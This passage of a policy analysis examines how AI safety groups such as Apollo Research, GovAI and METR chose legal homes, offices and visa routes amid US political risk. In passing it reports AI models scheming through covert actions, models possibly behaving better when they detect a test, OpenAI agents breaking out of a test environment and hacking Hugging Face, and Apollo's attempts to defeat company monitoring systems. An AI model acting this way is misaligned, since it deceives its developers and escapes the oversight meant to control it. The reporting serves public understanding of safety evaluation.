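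The claim is much weaker for access to models. In September 2026, the White House asked the frontier AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The companies restored access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, but AISI had no legal power to demand it. Access had also been unreliable before Trump returned to office. In 2024, Computer Weekly cited reporting that three of the four main developers had not given the institute the early access they had agreed to. A London evaluator without government backing would have less leverage than AISI, and a request from Washington could end its access just as easily.

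Computing power could become another point of dependence. In October 2026 the American chipmaker Nvidia offered British AI safety research $250 million of computing time over five years, supplied through its own cloud partners. Nobody had signed an agreement when Dina (2026) reported the offer in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research*. Koopman (2026), in *Nvidia's $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'*, covered the concern that it would deepen Britain's reliance on American technology. For a small research group, the computing time might be well worth that risk, provided the group could continue its work if the supply stopped.

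In April 2026 Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promised to work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Such partnerships would not oblige an American company to hand over a model. Parliament could let AISI require companies operating in Britain to provide access to their models, but ministers were still struggling to agree on how far AI rules should go (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026).

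## Apollo Research: London staff, a US legal home, then US offices

Apollo Research, one of the first tenants of LISA's London office, tests AI models for scheming, in which a model appears to do what its developers want while covertly pursuing other goals. Between 2023 and 2026 it changed its legal form, its funding, its offices and how it gets access to models. It announced most of these changes as it made them, so we can compare the reasons it gave with American politics at the time.

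### A London team under an American charity

*Announcing Apollo Research* (Hobbhahn, 2023) introduced a London organization in May 2023 with a starting team of eight, one of whom would arrive a few months later. The team hoped to act as an outside auditor for the companies building the most advanced AI. The announcement did not explain the choice of London, and Apollo does not appear to have explained it since. The likeliest reasons are that many of the founders had worked together before, and that London had other safety researchers and a government taking an early interest in AI safety. In its first year Apollo sent policy recommendations to the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce and presented at the government's AI safety summit, according to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*.

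The staff stayed in London for a long time. Apollo's early home was a co-working space in Whitechapel, east London, where a reporter for Prospect met Hobbhahn. In the autumn of 2025, more than eight months after Donald Trump returned to office, Apollo was still recruiting researchers to work on site in London, in a building it shared with LISA. The advertisement, *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, offered £100,000 to £200,000 a year and UK visa sponsorship.

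Apollo's legal home was in the US from the start, through its fiscal sponsor, the US research charity Rethink Priorities. Hobbhahn expected Apollo to leave the sponsor after six to twelve months. He had not decided on its next legal form but was considering a nonprofit and a public benefit corporation.

Most of the early money we can trace was American too. Hobbhahn estimated in May 2023 that Apollo was $1.4 million short for its first year and could usefully spend another $7 million to $10 million in total. Good Ventures' *Apollo Research* (2023) records a June 2023 grant of $1,535,480 for startup costs. Good Ventures is a US foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's advice. Open Philanthropy later recommended another $2,178,700 for general support, which brought the two grants to about $3.7 million.

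Apollo worked under an American charity, Rethink Priorities, which exposed it to one political risk and partly protected it from another. If the IRS had revoked Rethink Priorities' tax exemption over an unrelated project, foundations would have needed another way to pay Apollo, even though its team was in London. A ban on foreign grants would probably have hurt Apollo less than LISA, because American foundations could have given the money to Rethink Priorities, which could then have paid for the work in London. This would not have helped if the ban also covered American charities' own spending abroad. Stricter US visa rules would have made little difference, since Apollo had no American office.

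### A company with investors

Apollo Research (2026) announced on 20 January that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor and becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC). Its reasons were commercial. Demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly, and it expected it would be "hard to serve this demand at scale as a non-profit". It also believed safety research and tools were far behind what the risks required, and that catching up would take a "significantly larger scale, which is easier to achieve as a PBC".

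A charity has no shares to sell, so it cannot raise money from investors who expect a return. As a company, Apollo raised an undisclosed amount in a first round led by the venture firm 50Y, with nine other investors, to fund a product team. The team builds Watcher, a tool that monitors AI coding agents and can block what they do. Shares also help with hiring. Apollo Research's *Careers at Apollo* advertises equity alongside salary, and a charity could not offer equity to researchers who might otherwise join OpenAI or Anthropic.

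US law does not allow a charity to hand its assets to a private company for less than they are worth, so Apollo hired a valuation firm to price the intellectual property it wanted to transfer, then bought it from the nonprofit at that price. Apollo had not decided what would happen to the nonprofit, but said the remaining funds would go towards the nonprofit's mission, for example by supporting the field of AI evaluation.

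Apollo also tried to protect its mission from its new shareholders. It reserved one of its three board seats, and a second if the board grows to six, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts about AI. These seats would help if investors pressed Apollo to soften a finding about a customer, but they would not protect it from a hostile government.

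Apollo was considering the change to a PBC before Trump's second term. Hobbhahn described the option in May 2023, under the Biden administration, and wrote that the choice would depend on how much philanthropic money was available and on whether Apollo could find a product that both increased safety and made money. By January 2026 it was building such a product. Some facts would also fit a political motive. A PBC has no tax exemption for the IRS to revoke, and Apollo announced the change exactly one year after Trump's inauguration, when charities in other fields were worrying about their status.

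In the 2023 announcement, Hobbhahn was warier of this route. He thought that selling audits could create bad incentives and that, ideally, philanthropy or public money would pay for everything. Apollo may have changed its mind because it had a product, because grants could not cover what it wanted to do, or both. It still expected philanthropy to fund part of its governance work and research. US foundations can fund a company's charitable work, but they have to monitor how the company spends the money.

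The timing is harder to explain, because Hobbhahn had expected Apollo to leave its sponsor within a year and it took almost 32 months. Politics could have affected when Apollo left, but Apollo has given no sign that it did, and raising money from ten investors takes time regardless of politics.

### Which country's law applies

A public benefit corporation is formed under US state law, so the change kept Apollo's legal home in the United States. Apollo did not name the state in its announcement, but many companies with venture investors choose Delaware. The state matters for political risk because its courts would hear disputes about the board and its attorney general would have more authority over the company than those of other states.

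Apollo also has a British company, Apollo Research AI Ltd, registered in England and Wales as number 15289159. Customers who sign up for Watcher contract with this company. The terms of service put the contract under English law and the English courts, and give a London address.

The British company probably dates from well before the change of legal form. Companies House, the UK's company register, also lists an Apollo Research Ltd, which seems to be unrelated because its only director is not one of Apollo's founders. That director was appointed in April 2022, and the number of Apollo's company is about 1.2 million higher than that of Apollo Research Ltd. Companies House numbers new companies roughly in order and adds over 800,000 a year, so Apollo's company was probably registered around late 2023. If so, its registration cannot have been a reaction to the 2024 US election. An organization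 with employees in London had practical reasons to set up a local company, including payroll and visa sponsorship.

The terms of service also state that the British company owns all the intellectual property in Watcher. This may be standard wording, but if it is accurate, one of Apollo's more valuable assets belongs to a company outside the United States. A US court order against the American corporation would not directly reach the software, though it could reach any shares the corporation holds in the British company. Apollo has not publicly explained how the two companies are related.

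This structure shields Apollo from some American decisions but not others. The IRS can still audit the American company's taxes, but the company has no charitable status to lose. Stricter US visa rules would not affect the London staff, who depend on the British immigration system. A ban on foreign grants would matter less to Apollo because it can also raise money from investors and customers.

An investigation could still reach Apollo easily. The Federal Trade Commission, which has included METR in its inquiry into the dangers of AI, can demand records from an American company. Its consumer protection powers apply to bodies run for profit, so they cover Apollo more clearly as a PBC than they did when it operated under a charity. Keeping records in London might not prevent this, because if the American company owns the British one, a US court would probably treat the British company's documents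 as under its parent's control and could order the parent to produce them.

The British company would not protect Apollo's access to AI models. Watcher uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to judge what a customer's agents are doing, and its terms list all three suppliers as located in the United States. The customers' data is stored on Amazon servers in London. If the US government restricted foreign companies' use of those models, Apollo would still have its data and English contracts but would need to replace the models. Neither company would help with a rule like the one of June 2026 that barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, since it applied to people rather than organizations.

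### San Francisco and Washington

Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced a San Francisco office with three people and a goal of more than ten by the end of the year. Apollo was recruiting for its scheming research and its monitoring team in both San Francisco and London. By November it said most of its staff were based in one of those two cities.

Apollo did not say why it chose San Francisco, but its new business suggests some reasons. It wanted to sell Watcher to companies that build or use AI agents heavily, many of which are in the Bay Area. The area is also the main centre of AI safety research, which helps with hiring. The office came less than four months after the investment, which fits a company spending new money on growth.

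The update also mentions visa sponsorship and "internal transfers", which are easier for an organization with companies in two countries. Apollo did not specify a visa, but the usual American one for such transfers is the L-1, which lets a business bring in managers or people with specialized knowledge who have worked for a related company abroad for at least one of the previous three years. Unlike the ordinary H-1B, the L-1 has no annual quota, so a researcher from Germany could start in London on a British visa and move to San Francisco a year later without entering the H-1B lottery. This partly makes up for the cap-exempt H-1B visas that an organization ordinarily loses access to when it becomes a PBC. The London employer and the American company must be properly related, and the US government can still refuse individual cases or tighten the rules.

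Apollo said it planned to open a Washington office in June 2026, "responding to significantly increased US government interest in our work". Staff there would explain the risks of scheming and loss of control to officials and help develop policy, especially on government purchasing and national security. Apollo had already advertised a Washington job managing its relations with US intelligence agencies at the end of 2025, so its plans there predate its change of legal form.

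The Washington office may have opened later than planned, or stayed very small. In November 2026, Apollo's website listed the San Francisco office among the year's developments but not a Washington one, and its careers page did not mention Washington. Apollo still had contact with the US government. Apollo Research's *Our blog* includes a post from 30 September 2026 about Hobbhahn testifying to the US Senate.

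Apollo had worked with several governments from London long before this. Its *Our Current Policy Positions* describes meetings between its governance team and officials from the EU's AI Office, the UK's AI Safety Institute, Singapore and a UN advisory body. Apollo also advised the US government under President Biden, including by responding when the National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for comments on the agency's duties under Biden's executive order on AI. Apollo could evidently write submissions and attend meetings without a Washington office. An office becomes more useful when officials ask for help often or want to discuss subjects they would rather not put in an email to London.

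### Why embedded evaluation favours being close

For its first two years, Apollo tested models remotely. It checked early versions of OpenAI and Anthropic models before release and contributed its findings to the companies' safety reports. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside testers secure access to checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. A researcher in London can use this kind of access almost as well as one in San Francisco.

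Apollo could also do more ambitious joint work from London. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes how Apollo and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information that mattered to its task, fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. When OpenAI published the work in September 2025, Apollo was still advertising its research jobs only in London.

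Those results came with a caveat that has since become central to Apollo's argument for working inside the companies. A low rate of bad behaviour could mean that training worked, or that the model detected the test and behaved better than it otherwise would. It is hard to tell which from the finished model alone. An evaluator who can see the training data, the rewards the model received and its written reasoning at each stage has a better chance.

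In a series of posts in late September and early October 2026, Apollo argued that outside testing needs embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. In July, OpenAI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo said that testing final versions could not have caught this because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* reports that, after trying to defeat Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring systems from the outside, Apollo decided to focus mainly on embedded evaluations for its monitoring work.

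Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it would win contracts and influence if companies accepted it. The technical point about finished models still seems sound, and OpenAI's own caveat supports it. It is less clear whether evaluators need to work in the same building, since a company could in principle give an evaluator in London remote access to its training records.

So far, OpenAI has preferred to control evaluators' access physically. In a shorter pilot in the summer of 2026, it accepted one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research, a Berkeley safety nonprofit. According to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers on site, and the devices OpenAI issued to them never left the premises. AI companies were worried that embedded evaluators could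 take secrets to rivals. While that worry lasts, evaluators will probably have to live near the company's offices.

Another reason to be there is to talk to staff. A company's records are of limited use to an outsider who doesn't know which of thousands of training runs matters, but the engineers who ran them can usually tell them. Some of these conversations can happen by video call, although people tend to be more open with someone they see regularly.

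Apollo also has reason to be close to several companies at once. Apollo Research argued for outside review of training, while acknowledging that developers know far more about their own training than outsiders can learn. It argued that an evaluator can instead build expertise in scheming and spread the cost over several developers. For example, using invented figures, if this expertise costs $3 million a year and placing a team in each company costs another $1 million, assessing one company would cost $4 million, but assessing four would cost $1.75 million each. Apollo noted that this arrangement works only if outside review becomes normal practice. It also works better where the companies are close together, which favours the Bay Area and, to a lesser extent, London.

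### The pilot with OpenAI

The companies began to offer this access in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and on 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements for a first phase with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will put a team of six inside OpenAI for four months.

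The team will assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. It will examine whether training rewarded such behavior, whether demanding tests can bring it out, whether it has occurred while OpenAI staff used the models, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report, describes access to relevant code and datasets, training-run records, and checkpoints that the team can question directly.

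OpenAI kept a good deal of control. It will choose which employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo may suggest people. Access covers only agreed models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material for security reasons or to protect its intellectual property, but it agreed not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from them. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish anything it learns only from talking to an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it.

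Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that these terms do not meet Altman's promise. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* also reports that Apollo wanted the same access as an employee, including to records a developer might prefer to hide. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access.

Neither OpenAI nor Apollo appears to have named the city where the six will work. OpenAI has researchers at its San Francisco headquarters and in London. If the six work in London, Apollo could staff the team from its original office, and nobody would need a new visa. In San Francisco, the team would be twice the size of Apollo's entire office there in May, so Apollo would have to hire quickly or bring people over.

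Sending staff from London for four months would be awkward, because British and most other European citizens can visit the United States without a visa for at most 90 days, and hands-on work generally requires a work visa even for a shorter stay. An evaluator that already has an American company, an office and staff with the right to work there can start much sooner. Apollo opened its San Francisco office about six months before the agreement, so the office cannot have been a response to this contract. But Apollo had been working closely with OpenAI for years and may well have anticipated the demand.

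Demand for outside evaluation is now partly political. OpenAI presented its November agreements as a way to keep its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary AI safety agreement between the Trump administration and leading AI companies. Reuters reported that the administration and the AI companies had both promoted independent evaluation as a way to advance the technology safely without slowing it down. The administration was therefore helping to create work for Apollo, even though it had alarmed other American nonprofits.

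This demand could disappear as quickly as it arrived, because the accord is voluntary and OpenAI's pilot lasts only four months. If the administration or the companies lost interest, Apollo would have an expensive San Francisco office and fewer evaluations to do there. Its monitoring product, Watcher, gives it some protection because it has customers other than the AI companies. Apollo says Watcher processes trillions of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write, every month.

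### Threat or opportunity

All the new offices Apollo has opened or planned since January 2025 are in the United States. It is therefore unlikely that Apollo was secretly trying to escape American politics, because a group with that motive would probably not move more staff within reach of the government it feared. Apollo's British company also doesn't look like a second entity set up as insurance. It seems to predate the political threat, and it sells software from a city where much of Apollo's staff works.

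Politics influenced Apollo's choice of Washington, as it said openly. Officials were asking for its help, and it wanted to be near them. It would have had the same reason to open an office under any administration whose officials were interested in scheming, and its work with the US government began under Biden. Increased official interest may still explain why Apollo planned the office for 2026 rather than 2024, although it also had more money by then.

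Apollo gave no reason for opening its San Francisco office, so that choice is harder to judge. The British government's AI Security Institute chose the same city in May 2024, months before Trump won that year's election. Apollo had similar needs and, after January 2026, money from investors, so it would probably have opened the office whoever was president.

Apollo may nonetheless be better protected than an American evaluator with no foreign base. If US conditions became much worse, it could keep employing people in London, where it already has an office, a company and experience with visas. It has this option because it started in London, for reasons it never explained. The London base would protect its team and perhaps its software, but little of its money or its access to models.

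The protection Apollo gets from having staff in London will also shrink as its US operations grow. In 2025, a US rule against foreign staff at AI companies would have stopped some of Apollo's testing, but its employees would have kept their jobs and homes. If embedded work becomes Apollo's main business and happens mostly in San Francisco, the same rule could remove the people doing that work and leave their London colleagues unable to replace them.

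## GovAI's expansion from Britain to Washington

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) studies how governments and companies should manage AI, and trains people to work on the subject. It does not test models, so being near officials matters more to it than being near AI companies. Its main office is in London and, like Apollo, it has looked to Washington for its next one. Working there brings it closer to the people it wants to advise, but also gives critics more reason to call it a foreign organization meddling in American policy. Senator Ted Cruz made that accusation in 2024, before GovAI had any permanent staff in the city.

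### From Yale to Oxford and London

GovAI traces its history to a research group on the global politics of AI that started at Yale in 2016, followed by a programme at Oxford in 2017. Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founded the centre under its present name in 2018. It was part of the university's Future of Humanity Institute, so it did not need its own legal entity. GovAI does not explain the move from Yale, but the most likely reason is Dafoe's post at Oxford.

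GovAI left the university in 2021 because Dafoe had the chance to take a senior role at DeepMind. Oxford would not let him hold both posts, and GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on his appointment. According to *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, staff had already considered becoming a nonprofit because administrative costs would be much lower. Most of the centre's members also worked at other universities, companies and think tanks by then. The core team stayed in the same building in Oxford.

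The new nonprofit first operated without its own charity, under a fiscal sponsor called Effective Ventures, which hosted several effective altruism projects and whose trustees had authority over GovAI. GovAI called the arrangement temporary, but it lasted until 2024. In its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024*, published in May 2024, GovAI said it would set up independent bodies in the United States and Britain. It expected independence to make it easier to build a global presence and deepen its relationships with partners.

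GovAI's British company dates from 7 August 2024, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for CENTRE FOR THE GOVERNANCE OF AI*. An American 501(c)(3) charity, Centre for the Governance of AI, Inc., wholly controls the British nonprofit, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). GovAI's legal home was therefore in the United States, although its leaders worked in Britain.

GovAI has not said why it made the American body the parent. Funding is a plausible reason, because US foundations find it simpler to give to a US charity. In May 2024, GovAI named Open Philanthropy as its largest funder. Open Philanthropy lists four grants to GovAI from November 2024 and February 2025, totaling about $4.4 million. GovAI spent $6.07 million in 2024.

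In April 2025 GovAI moved its British staff from Oxford to a larger office in central London to gain a bigger pool of talent, closer contact with policymakers and stronger links to other civil society groups. It grew from about 20 full-time staff at the start of 2024 to 40 at the end of 2025. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts that year's spending at $11.9 million, almost double the 2024 figure.

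### The Washington office

On 13 November 2026, GovAI (2026) announced that it had opened a permanent office in Washington. It expected the coming years to be decisive for American policy on AI, and thought it could help meet a growing need for expertise and trained people. It had five people researching US policy and hoped to have dozens in the coming years. A US policy team of that size could rival the whole organization at the end of 2025.

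The announcement also covered two training programmes. One is a full-time, three-month fellowship, which took 13 people in autumn 2025 and 17 in summer 2026. The other is a part-time course for people who work in Congress, the executive branch or think tanks. Three groups had completed it, and a fourth was due to finish in December. The course seems to have grown out of an eight-week pilot that GovAI ran for current and future US policy practitioners in early 2023, though GovAI presented both programmes as new.

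The course is a weak reason to rent an office, since GovAI ran the 2025 version remotely. The fellowship is a better reason, because fellows use the three months to meet people who might later hire them, which is much harder to do from another country. GovAI can also meet officials more often from Washington. It had advised American agencies from Britain since at least 2022, mainly through written comments on subjects such as export controls on computer chips. Its director, Ben Garfinkel, and its head of policy, Markus Anderljung, had travelled to Washington for meetings. But GovAI said it spent "comparatively less time" with policymakers in the United States in 2024 than with those elsewhere.

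GovAI had given the same reason for moving to London. Its researchers in Oxford had already advised ministers and spent periods working inside British government departments, but GovAI still moved its office to be closer. The case for a Washington office was much stronger, because London was a short train journey from Oxford, while meetings in Washington meant crossing the Atlantic.

### What the foreign-agent law requires

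The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who do certain kinds of work in the United States for a foreign principal to register with the Justice Department and disclose what they do. Cruz quoted the law's two main conditions in his letter about GovAI.

The first is a connection to the foreign principal, which a person has by acting at its order or request or under its direction or control. People who work under someone whose activities a foreign principal directs, controls or largely finances also have this connection. Cruz reads "foreign principal" to include foreign nonprofits as well as foreign governments.

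The second condition is political activity in the United States in the principal's interests. Political activity includes anything intended to influence officials or the public on US domestic or foreign policy. Most of what a policy institute does would count, so whether it has to register depends largely on who controls and pays for the work.

The law exempts scholarly and scientific work. Cruz argued that this protects only people who do nothing else, citing a 2023 opinion in which the Justice Department advised that any political activity would cancel the exemption. For example, a British economist who gave a lecture in Chicago on AI and wages would probably be exempt. If a London institute then sent her to ask a Senate aide to change a bill, she would need a lawyer's advice on whether to register.

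### Cruz's letter and GovAI's reply

Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee and soon to be its chairman, wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland on 21 November 2024. He was responding to a San Francisco conference on AI companies' safety frameworks, which GovAI was hosting that week with the British government's AI Safety Institute (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He also objected to a US agreement with Britain on AI and a treaty with several European governments, according to Business Day's *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence* (2024). GovAI was his main example of a private group in what he saw as a European campaign to regulate American technology.

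He listed GovAI's political activities, which included sending comments to federal agencies, speaking at a Senate forum on AI and joining a government consortium on AI safety. He also wrote that its staff had "personally lobbied" policymakers in Washington. He cited GovAI's own annual report for much of this, so the facts were hardly in dispute, although GovAI had described the lobbying as meetings. GovAI later described the San Francisco event as an academic-style conference with presentations on 51 papers.

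Cruz's argument about foreign control was weaker. He called the American branch "merely a shell subsidiary" with a virtual office, and wrote that most of GovAI's officers and directors were foreign citizens. According to GovAI, the British company was the subsidiary. His source for the directors was Companies House, which covers only the British company. That company's board consisted of the Oxford researcher Toby Ord and two GovAI employees.

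The American parent had its own board, and by early 2025 three of its five members, including Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had posts at American institutions. Those posts do not establish their citizenship, and GovAI had invited two of the five only recently, so Cruz may have been right about the parent's board as well. His point that GovAI's leaders lived in Britain was stronger. If they directed the American work in practice, formal ownership might not have been a complete defence.

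Cruz's legal argument also had a gap. He wrote that GovAI was a foreign principal and concluded that it should register, but the law requires the agent to register. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* (2024), read him as arguing that the American branch was the agent because foreigners controlled it. That version makes more sense, but it depends on whether foreigners did control the branch. Cruz did not allege that a foreign government paid GovAI. He did mention its research with the British institute, and he could have added the staff it had lent to British government departments.

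The press release accompanying the letter, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), was more cautiously worded. It said that foreign groups doing such work "must generally register" and that GovAI did not appear to have done so.

In FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*, a spokesperson said GovAI knew of the request and would "cooperate fully with the relevant authorities" if required. The spokesperson also called GovAI "a strictly independent organisation", but did not address who owned the two bodies, though their ownership was GovAI's best answer to the charge.

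Cruz had asked the Justice Department to provide its records on GovAI by 12 December 2024. The department did not immediately respond to FedScoop, and it is unclear whether it ever answered Cruz. The administration changed less than six weeks after his deadline. GovAI's accounts of its policy work in 2024 and 2025 do not mention an investigation or a registration.

In July 2026, six House members asked the Justice Department to look into foreign-linked groups that try to influence AI policy, in a letter published by Rep. Gooden's office (2026). They were mainly worried about China and did not name GovAI. But they also asked whether organizations that campaign on AI infrastructure or export controls should register, and GovAI has published research on both.

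### Whether the letter prompted the office

An office in Washington would answer part of Cruz's complaint, since an organization with a lease, researchers and fellows in the city is hard to call a shell. For a group accused of being foreign, moving closer to the government could be the safer choice, so the direction of GovAI's move is weaker evidence about the role of political risk than the direction of Apollo's.

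The dates are better evidence, and they count against a political motive. In a May 2024 report, six months before the letter, GovAI said it hoped to hire one or two policy researchers in Washington and might set up a permanent team there if that went well. It expected the United States to be one of the most influential countries in AI governance. The report also included the plan for an American legal body, so the letter cannot have prompted that either.

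After the letter, the plan grew from one or two researchers to dozens. Cruz's accusation may have contributed, but GovAI's budget had nearly doubled and the whole organization was expanding. It also moved into its larger London office only five months after the letter, an odd choice if it mainly wanted to look less British. To rebut the charge alone, GovAI could have opened a small office with an American manager, which would have been much cheaper than two training programmes and a research team. It would probably have opened the Washington office even without the letter.

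The letter may have had more influence on how GovAI presents itself. Its annual report of May 2024 uses British spelling, and the next one, from early 2025, uses American spelling. The 2026 announcement describes GovAI as founded at Yale in 2016, whereas the history on its website gives Oxford in 2018. Both changes make GovAI look more American, but they would also suit an institute with a new American parent trying to reach American readers, so they are weak evidence of worry about the law.

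GovAI's research changed too. Cruz had accused GovAI of promoting European-style regulation. Its US work in 2025 covered export promotion, the cost of building data centres in America and how the Labor Department could carry out its part of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Choosing subjects the administration cares about could make GovAI less of a target, but any institute that wanted policymakers in Washington to listen would have reason to do the same.

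The Washington office may not protect GovAI much. The law applies to political activity inside the United States, so a larger Washington team gives critics more activity to question. GovAI's protection depends mainly on who directs that team and who pays for it. GovAI's known large funders are mostly American, and only one of the four directors it listed in 2026 was at a British institution. But the announcement did not say who runs the Washington office or how much of its research agenda is decided in London.

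Having an American parent is also a risk. GovAI's *Privacy Policy*, updated in July 2026, still describes the British company as a subsidiary. If the IRS revoked the parent's tax exemption, it would harm the organization that controls the London office. Making the British company the parent would put GovAI's legal home beyond the reach of the IRS, and would also make Cruz's description of GovAI accurate.

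## METR in Berkeley and FAR.AI in Singapore

Apollo and GovAI started in Britain and expanded into the United States. METR and FAR.AI are both American nonprofits based in Berkeley, subject to the same tax authority, visa rules and federal agencies. If political risk decided where such groups go, it should have pushed both in roughly the same direction. In 2026 METR kept hiring in Berkeley, although the Federal Trade Commission included it in an inquiry that year. FAR.AI opened an office in Singapore, its first outside the United States.

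### Where METR hires

In its job advertisement *Technical Recruiter*, online in November 2024, METR described itself as a team of about 20 people who worked in person in Berkeley. *Senior Software Engineer*, online the following April, offered Berkeley or hybrid work, and remote work "for exceptional candidates". An advertisement for researchers, still online in November 2025, was more flexible, giving the location as "Berkeley, California (preferred), Hybrid, or Remote".

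The advertisements from 2026 look stricter. In March, METR (2026) advertised for a cloud engineer and a researcher and tagged both jobs as on-site in Berkeley. In November, *METR — Unlimited PTO Jobs*, a job board's profile of the organization, listed every open role as on-site. These tags may not mean that METR stopped accepting remote researchers within a few months.

The dates do not support that conclusion. The "hybrid or remote" advertisement was online in November 2025, but its text seems to be about two years older. In it, METR mentions Anthropic's "recent" Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic published in September 2023, and says its technical team has about 12 people. The pay also looks old. It was $158,000 to $276,000 a year, compared with roughly $286,000 to $503,000 for the researcher's job in March 2026. METR had probably left an old page online. An undated list of openings,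 also online in November 2025, supports this, because METR had already marked nearly every job on it as on-site. The one remote job was for a contractor.

The tag is also less strict than it sounds. In the March advertisement, METR asked its researchers to be in the office three to five days a week, and invited applicants to mention it if that was a problem. It also kept open a general application form, first posted in January 2023, for people who fit no current vacancy. The form says METR "fairly strongly" prefers technical staff who can come in, but that "remote is not a complete dealbreaker". METR expects operations staff to relocate.

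Job advertisements are good evidence of whom an organization wants to recruit and where, but not of where its existing staff live, since a researcher who joined remotely in 2023 would not appear in them. They seldom give reasons, and a new tag may come from new recruiting software. They also cannot rule out a foreign company with a bank account and no employees, because such a company would not advertise jobs. METR seems to have preferred Berkeley all along and to have become somewhat firmer about it as it grew.

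In November 2026, the job board listed one METR opening elsewhere, a policy role in Washington. METR does not mention an office there, and one vacancy does not show that it has one. Its website lists 27 technical staff and six operations staff, besides its leaders and policy team, and no foreign office. METR does not say where each person lives, so a few could be abroad.

METR's work gives it a reason to stay in Berkeley. The job advertised in METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* (August 2026) includes running sensitive evaluations while keeping in touch with AI companies and regulators. METR had just spent three months on a programme to assess risks across the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters across the bay in San Francisco, and one METR researcher worked on OpenAI's premises that summer. According to METR's *Careers*, hiring usually includes some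 mix of tests and interviews, among them an in-person trial of about two days.

Closeness to funders explains METR's choice of Berkeley less well. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, which excludes many of the richest people near its office. Some of its donors, such as the Packard Foundation, are in the Bay Area, but others include individuals from the New York trading firm Jane Street, the Pew Charitable Trusts in Philadelphia, a fund run by the German donation platform Effektiv Spenden, and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of METR's income comes from the European Union's AI Office, which pays it for technical help with assessing loss-of-control risks. METR could deal with most of these funders from almost anywhere.

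### A visa that depends on charitable status

Many of the people METR wants to hire are not American. In its *Head of Operations* advertisement, online in September 2024, METR wrote that it could "likely sponsor a cap-exempt H-1B visa" for applicants without permission to work in the United States. It repeated the offer in nearly the same words in 2026.

The H-1B lets an American employer hire a foreigner for a job that normally requires a degree, usually for up to six years. Congress limits most employers to a combined 85,000 new visas a year, and the government picks among the applicants by lottery. Universities, nonprofits affiliated with them, and nonprofit or government research organizations are exempt from the limit. To qualify as a nonprofit research organization, an employer must be recognized by the IRS as tax-exempt, and research must be a fundamental part of its work. METR has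 a strong case for exemption because it is a nonprofit whose main product is research, but it has reason to write "likely" because immigration officials decide each petition.

Suppose METR and a for-profit evaluator each want to hire a researcher from Warsaw in November. METR can file a visa petition at once, and if it pays for fast processing it could have an answer within a few weeks. The company has to register in March, win a place in the visa lottery and wait until October for the researcher to start. If it loses, it can try again a year later.

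The exemption ties METR to the United States more tightly than a lease does, because it depends on METR being an American employer with American tax-exempt status. If the IRS revoked that status, METR would probably have to enter the visa lottery to hire foreign staff. This would do less damage than it once would have, because the government now weights the lottery towards better-paid jobs and METR pays well. But METR could no longer hire foreign staff on these visas all year round.

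A foreign base would not be much of a substitute, because the visa only covers work in the United States. A Brazilian researcher whom METR employs in Berkeley would need a British visa to work for a METR company in London, as would most of her foreign colleagues. Staff on cap-exempt visas also find it harder to leave for an AI company, which would normally have to enter them in the lottery. That helps METR keep people it could not outbid OpenAI for. Apollo gave up the exemption when it became a company, but it can still transfer people from London to its San Francisco office.

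### The $100,000 charge

President Trump's proclamation *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (White House, 2025) barred new H-1B workers from entering the United States unless their employer paid $100,000. It took effect on 21 September 2025 and was to last 12 months unless he extended it.

Nonprofits did not know at first whether the H-1B fee covered them. Bloomberg Government's *H-1B Fee’s Sparse Details Sow Confusion at Schools, Nonprofits* reports that the White House reassured most employers that the fee would apply only to petitions filed after the next lottery. That was little help to employers exempt from the lottery, who file at other times. USCIS (2025), the agency that decides the petitions, then explained that the fee applied to new petitions for people outside the United States who had no valid H-1B visa. It also applied to some people already in the country,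 mainly those who could not switch to the new visa without leaving.

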